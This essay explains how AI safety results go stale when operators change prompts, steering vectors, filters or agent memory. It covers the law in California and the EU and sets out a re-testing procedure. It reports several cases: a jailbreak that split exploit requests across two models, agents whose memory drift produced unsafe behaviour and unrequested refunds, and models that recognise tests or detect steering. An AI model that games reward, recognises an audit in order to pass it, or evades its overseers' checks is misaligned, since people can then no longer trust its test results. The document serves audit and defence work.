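The number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test. Ten methods that an operator can switch on or off give 45 pairs and 1,024 configurations. Bai and colleagues list this as an open problem in the field, writing that the way layered interventions interact "is poorly understood".

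The few studies of combinations suggest that operators should design the layers together. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) used a steering vector to make a model write code with fewer security flaws, but the code then often didn't work correctly. The researchers added a second vector for correctness, which they built by comparing correct and incorrect programs that the model wrote with the first vector on. They used only programs that passed a security checker, so that differences in security would not affect the comparison.

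*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes steering models towards harmful patterns of conversation, then using the steered models' answers to write a protective system prompt. This prompt worked significantly better than generic protective prompts. An operator who had tested prompts only on the unsteered model would not have known which harmful patterns the prompt needed to counter.

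The same study shows how a re-test can miss the problem. On 520 standard harmful requests, the steered models did no worse than the originals, which the researchers took as evidence that the steering was well targeted. But an operator who repeated only this test would have approved models deliberately steered to harm their users over a long conversation.

When a classifier blocks Fable 5.1, another model takes over, so Anthropic repeated part of its alignment audit with the classifiers and replacement models in place. Several scores got slightly worse because the replacement sometimes behaved less well. It was also less capable, which limits the harm it could do. The repeat audit used about 720 investigations per model, compared with about 4,100 in the main audit, so it was more likely to miss rare behaviour.

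Attackers can add their own components to a system, such as another model. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get working software exploits from Fable 5.1 and never succeeded using that model alone. In four sessions, they split the task into harmless-looking requests and got a working exploit with the help of a second, weaker model. Testing Fable 5.1 by itself could not have revealed this method. Fable 5.1 may have added little, though, because Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided.

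### Drift through context and memory

A configuration can also change without anyone editing it. Many agents keep notes from earlier conversations, and the software adds them to the model's input. These notes affect the next answer in the same way as a system prompt, but the operator may never have read them.

Suppose a pharmacy customer asks for short answers, and the assistant saves that preference. After several rounds of summarising, the note might read "customer does not want warnings". *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this semantic drift and gives the similar example of a mild preference that becomes a strong one through repeated rewriting. It distinguishes this from procedural drift, where an agent reinforces a poor way of doing a task, and goal drift, where biased memories cause an agent to depart from its original instructions.

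The paper proposes measuring semantic drift as

drift = 1 − similarity(current memory, trusted record)

where another model first turns each text into a list of numbers. An operator could use this as an alarm, but a small drift score would not show that the memory is safe. Two notes that differ only by the word "not" can have very similar lists of numbers and opposite meanings.

Experiments have found that memory alone can weaken safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent on requests for harmful programs and found it less safe when it could use strategies distilled from its earlier work than when it had no memory. Other agents drew on records of past successes and failures, and some learned shortcuts to a good rating. A customer service agent, for example, began to offer refunds that nobody had asked for. In that experiment, the change could be abrupt and follow from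 particular incidents, so a test from last week may be a poor guide to how the agent behaves this week.

*MemEvoBench* (2026) tests the same problem more systematically, with questions in seven domains and tasks in 20 simulated workplaces. It mixes accurate memories with misleading ones and lets them build up over several rounds through hostile insertions, unreliable tool results and biased feedback. The models it tested became substantially less safe, and fixed protective prompts were not enough to prevent this.

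A model's behaviour can drift within a single conversation, even without stored memory. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier. The pattern was not widespread, but single-message tests can't detect it.

### Steering as a way to test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is. Some developers therefore repeat the audit while using steering to suppress the model's internal signs that it is being tested.

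*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations before its release in 2025. The researchers found directions related to testing by using sparse autoencoders and by comparing activations on phrases that introduced a scenario as fictional or real. Steering along these directions made the model mention being tested less often. According to the forum essay *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%.

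Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's system card, reports that the model's activations showed awareness of being tested in about 29% of audit scenarios. Steering the model to suppress this awareness made it cooperate more with misuse and harmful system prompts, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with this steering, the model misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

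A steered model is a different configuration that nobody plans to deploy, so the 8% for Sonnet 4.5 does not estimate its failure rate in use. Steering can also weaken refusals, whatever the vector is for. When steered, Mythos Preview cooperated more with misuse but was hardly more deceptive, which could be due to weaker refusals or to lost awareness of the test. Comparing these results with the effect of unrelated vectors of the same strength would help separate the two explanations.

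An auditor can avoid this problem by reading the activations without changing them. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions. In one simulated conversation, a lonely user became dependent on the model over many months. The model behaved well throughout, and nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the conversation as a graded exercise.

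In other cases, the model apparently recognised a test of whether it would refuse, and complied with the request anyway. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look worse, as well as better, than it would be in real use. Anthropic took most of these examples from an early version of Mythos 5.1 and from conversations that its monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

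Models' ability to tell when they are being tested is likely to remain a problem. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 talked about being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### Models that notice steering

Using steering this way assumes that the model doesn't detect it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion weights to report when a vector had been added to their activations and to name the concept it represented. They trained the models with LoRA on 500 concepts, such as "London", then tested them on 121 concepts not used in training.

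The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the added vectors and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. The worst, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the seven models reported a vector when none had been added. Before this training, no model detected more than 8.1%.

In theory, how easily a model can detect a vector depends on

α × √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where Σ describes how much the activations normally vary in each direction. If v points along a single independent direction, this is just the size of the added shift divided by the normal spread. A shift of 3 is easy to notice where the activations normally vary by 1, and hard to notice where they vary by 10. As this predicts, detection by Gemma 2 9B rose sharply with strength, from 0% at α = 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

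The models had learned to recognise a particular kind of vector, not interference in general. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used different statistical methods to build other vectors for the same concepts. Gemma detected at least 64% of the vectors whose cosine similarity to the training type was about 0.7 or more, but at most 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3. An auditor might therefore avoid detection by building vectors that differ enough from the training type.

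Detecting a vector did not help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. Part of the gap arose because strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones still gave fluent wrong answers.

The training also had serious side effects. Even without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%. Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the LoRA change at 90% strength raised that accuracy to 33.2% and kept detection at 100%.

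Steering would still affect a model that notices it, but the auditor could no longer be sure what the result means, because the model would have a new clue that it was being tested. Steering is meant to remove such clues. Fonseca Rivera and Africa did not show a model using this clue to behave better, and they had trained their model specifically to detect steering vectors. Tests in 2025 found that production Claude models detected steering unreliably without such training. Developers can probably keep using steering in audits for now, but should check regularly whether their newest models can detect it.

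### What the rules require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's main law on advanced AI, leaves developers much of the decision about whether earlier safety tests still count. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

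The law doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires those large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they decide when a modification is large enough to require a new report. A developer could write a rule that covers new system prompts, steering vectors and filters, or one that covers only further training. The law requires the developer to follow its published framework, so the wording affects which changes require a new report.

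Configurations can change quickly after a release. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced in Fable 5's system card that in a narrow range of cases it would alter requests and steer the model, without telling the user, to keep the model from helping with frontier AI development. After strong criticism, the company replaced this within 48 hours with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists a June 11 update, two days after publication, covering the revised safeguards.

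The pharmacy has no such duty under the California law, because the law applies to companies that train frontier models. Bad advice to one customer also falls far below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a model provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other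 general-purpose models.

Prompting requires no training. Building a steering vector from 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each takes roughly 10¹⁶ operations on a model with 70 billion weights. Even if that counted as training, the lower threshold is more than two million times higher.

Training compute is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. Training on the 100 harmless examples that undid most refusals in some of Guo and colleagues' models would also fall far below the threshold. The Commission chose the figure because it expects modifications of that size to change a model significantly, which doesn't imply that smaller ones are safe. It accepts that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and says it may revise the approach. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could interpret the law differently.

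The original provider has broader duties. The European Commission treats the provider's later development as part of the same model's lifecycle, and providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk continuously. They can't avoid the systemic-risk classification by pointing to their filters or other safeguards. A provider that changes only its system prompt therefore still has the same model in law, and any duty to assess systemic risk continues. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it enforces these obligations with fines from August 2, 2026.

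Under either of these texts, adding a steering vector would not require the pharmacy to repeat the developer's safety tests. The pharmacy may have other duties as the provider of a finished AI system.

### What a sound re-test includes

The operator should start by recording the whole configuration. This includes a hash of the weights, the full system prompt, each steering vector with its layers and strength, the sampling settings, the filters and their thresholds, any replacement model, and the rules for memory. Without this record, nobody can later tell which system a test result applies to.

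The pharmacy should then test the old and new configurations on the same requests, including plain harmful requests, known attack prompts and harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse. Detecting a small increase in risk requires a large test. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2%, the pharmacy needs about 2,300 harmful requests for each configuration if it compares the two sets of answers as independent samples.

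If an operator can adjust a method's strength, safety tests should cover the whole range the operator might use. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) measured attack success, compliance with unsafe requests, general knowledge, coherence and the steered trait at every strength for models steered during fine-tuning. For steering at deployment time, it measured only the trait and coherence. Operators need all five measurements for deployment-time steering too, because a steering vector can weaken refusals while leaving answers fluent.

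A fixed list of attacks is too easy a test because real attackers adapt. Anthropic's automated attacker can call the protected model up to 400 times per task. It gets feedback when the safeguards block it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A smaller operator could run a cheaper version against its own prompt and filters.

The test should also include long conversations and agents with weeks of realistic memory, some of it wrong. The operator should test the full system with every filter and replacement model switched on, then remove one part at a time to see which ones affect the results.

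For a capable model, the auditor should also check whether it can tell the test from real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) checked this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, where their main test placed models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. If a model can easily tell the difference, a good score is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use, and the operator should rely more on monitoring it there.

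The pharmacy should repeat the relevant tests whenever it edits a prompt, changes a vector or switches models. If its assistant keeps memories, it also needs to test on a schedule, using copies of memories from real customer conversations.
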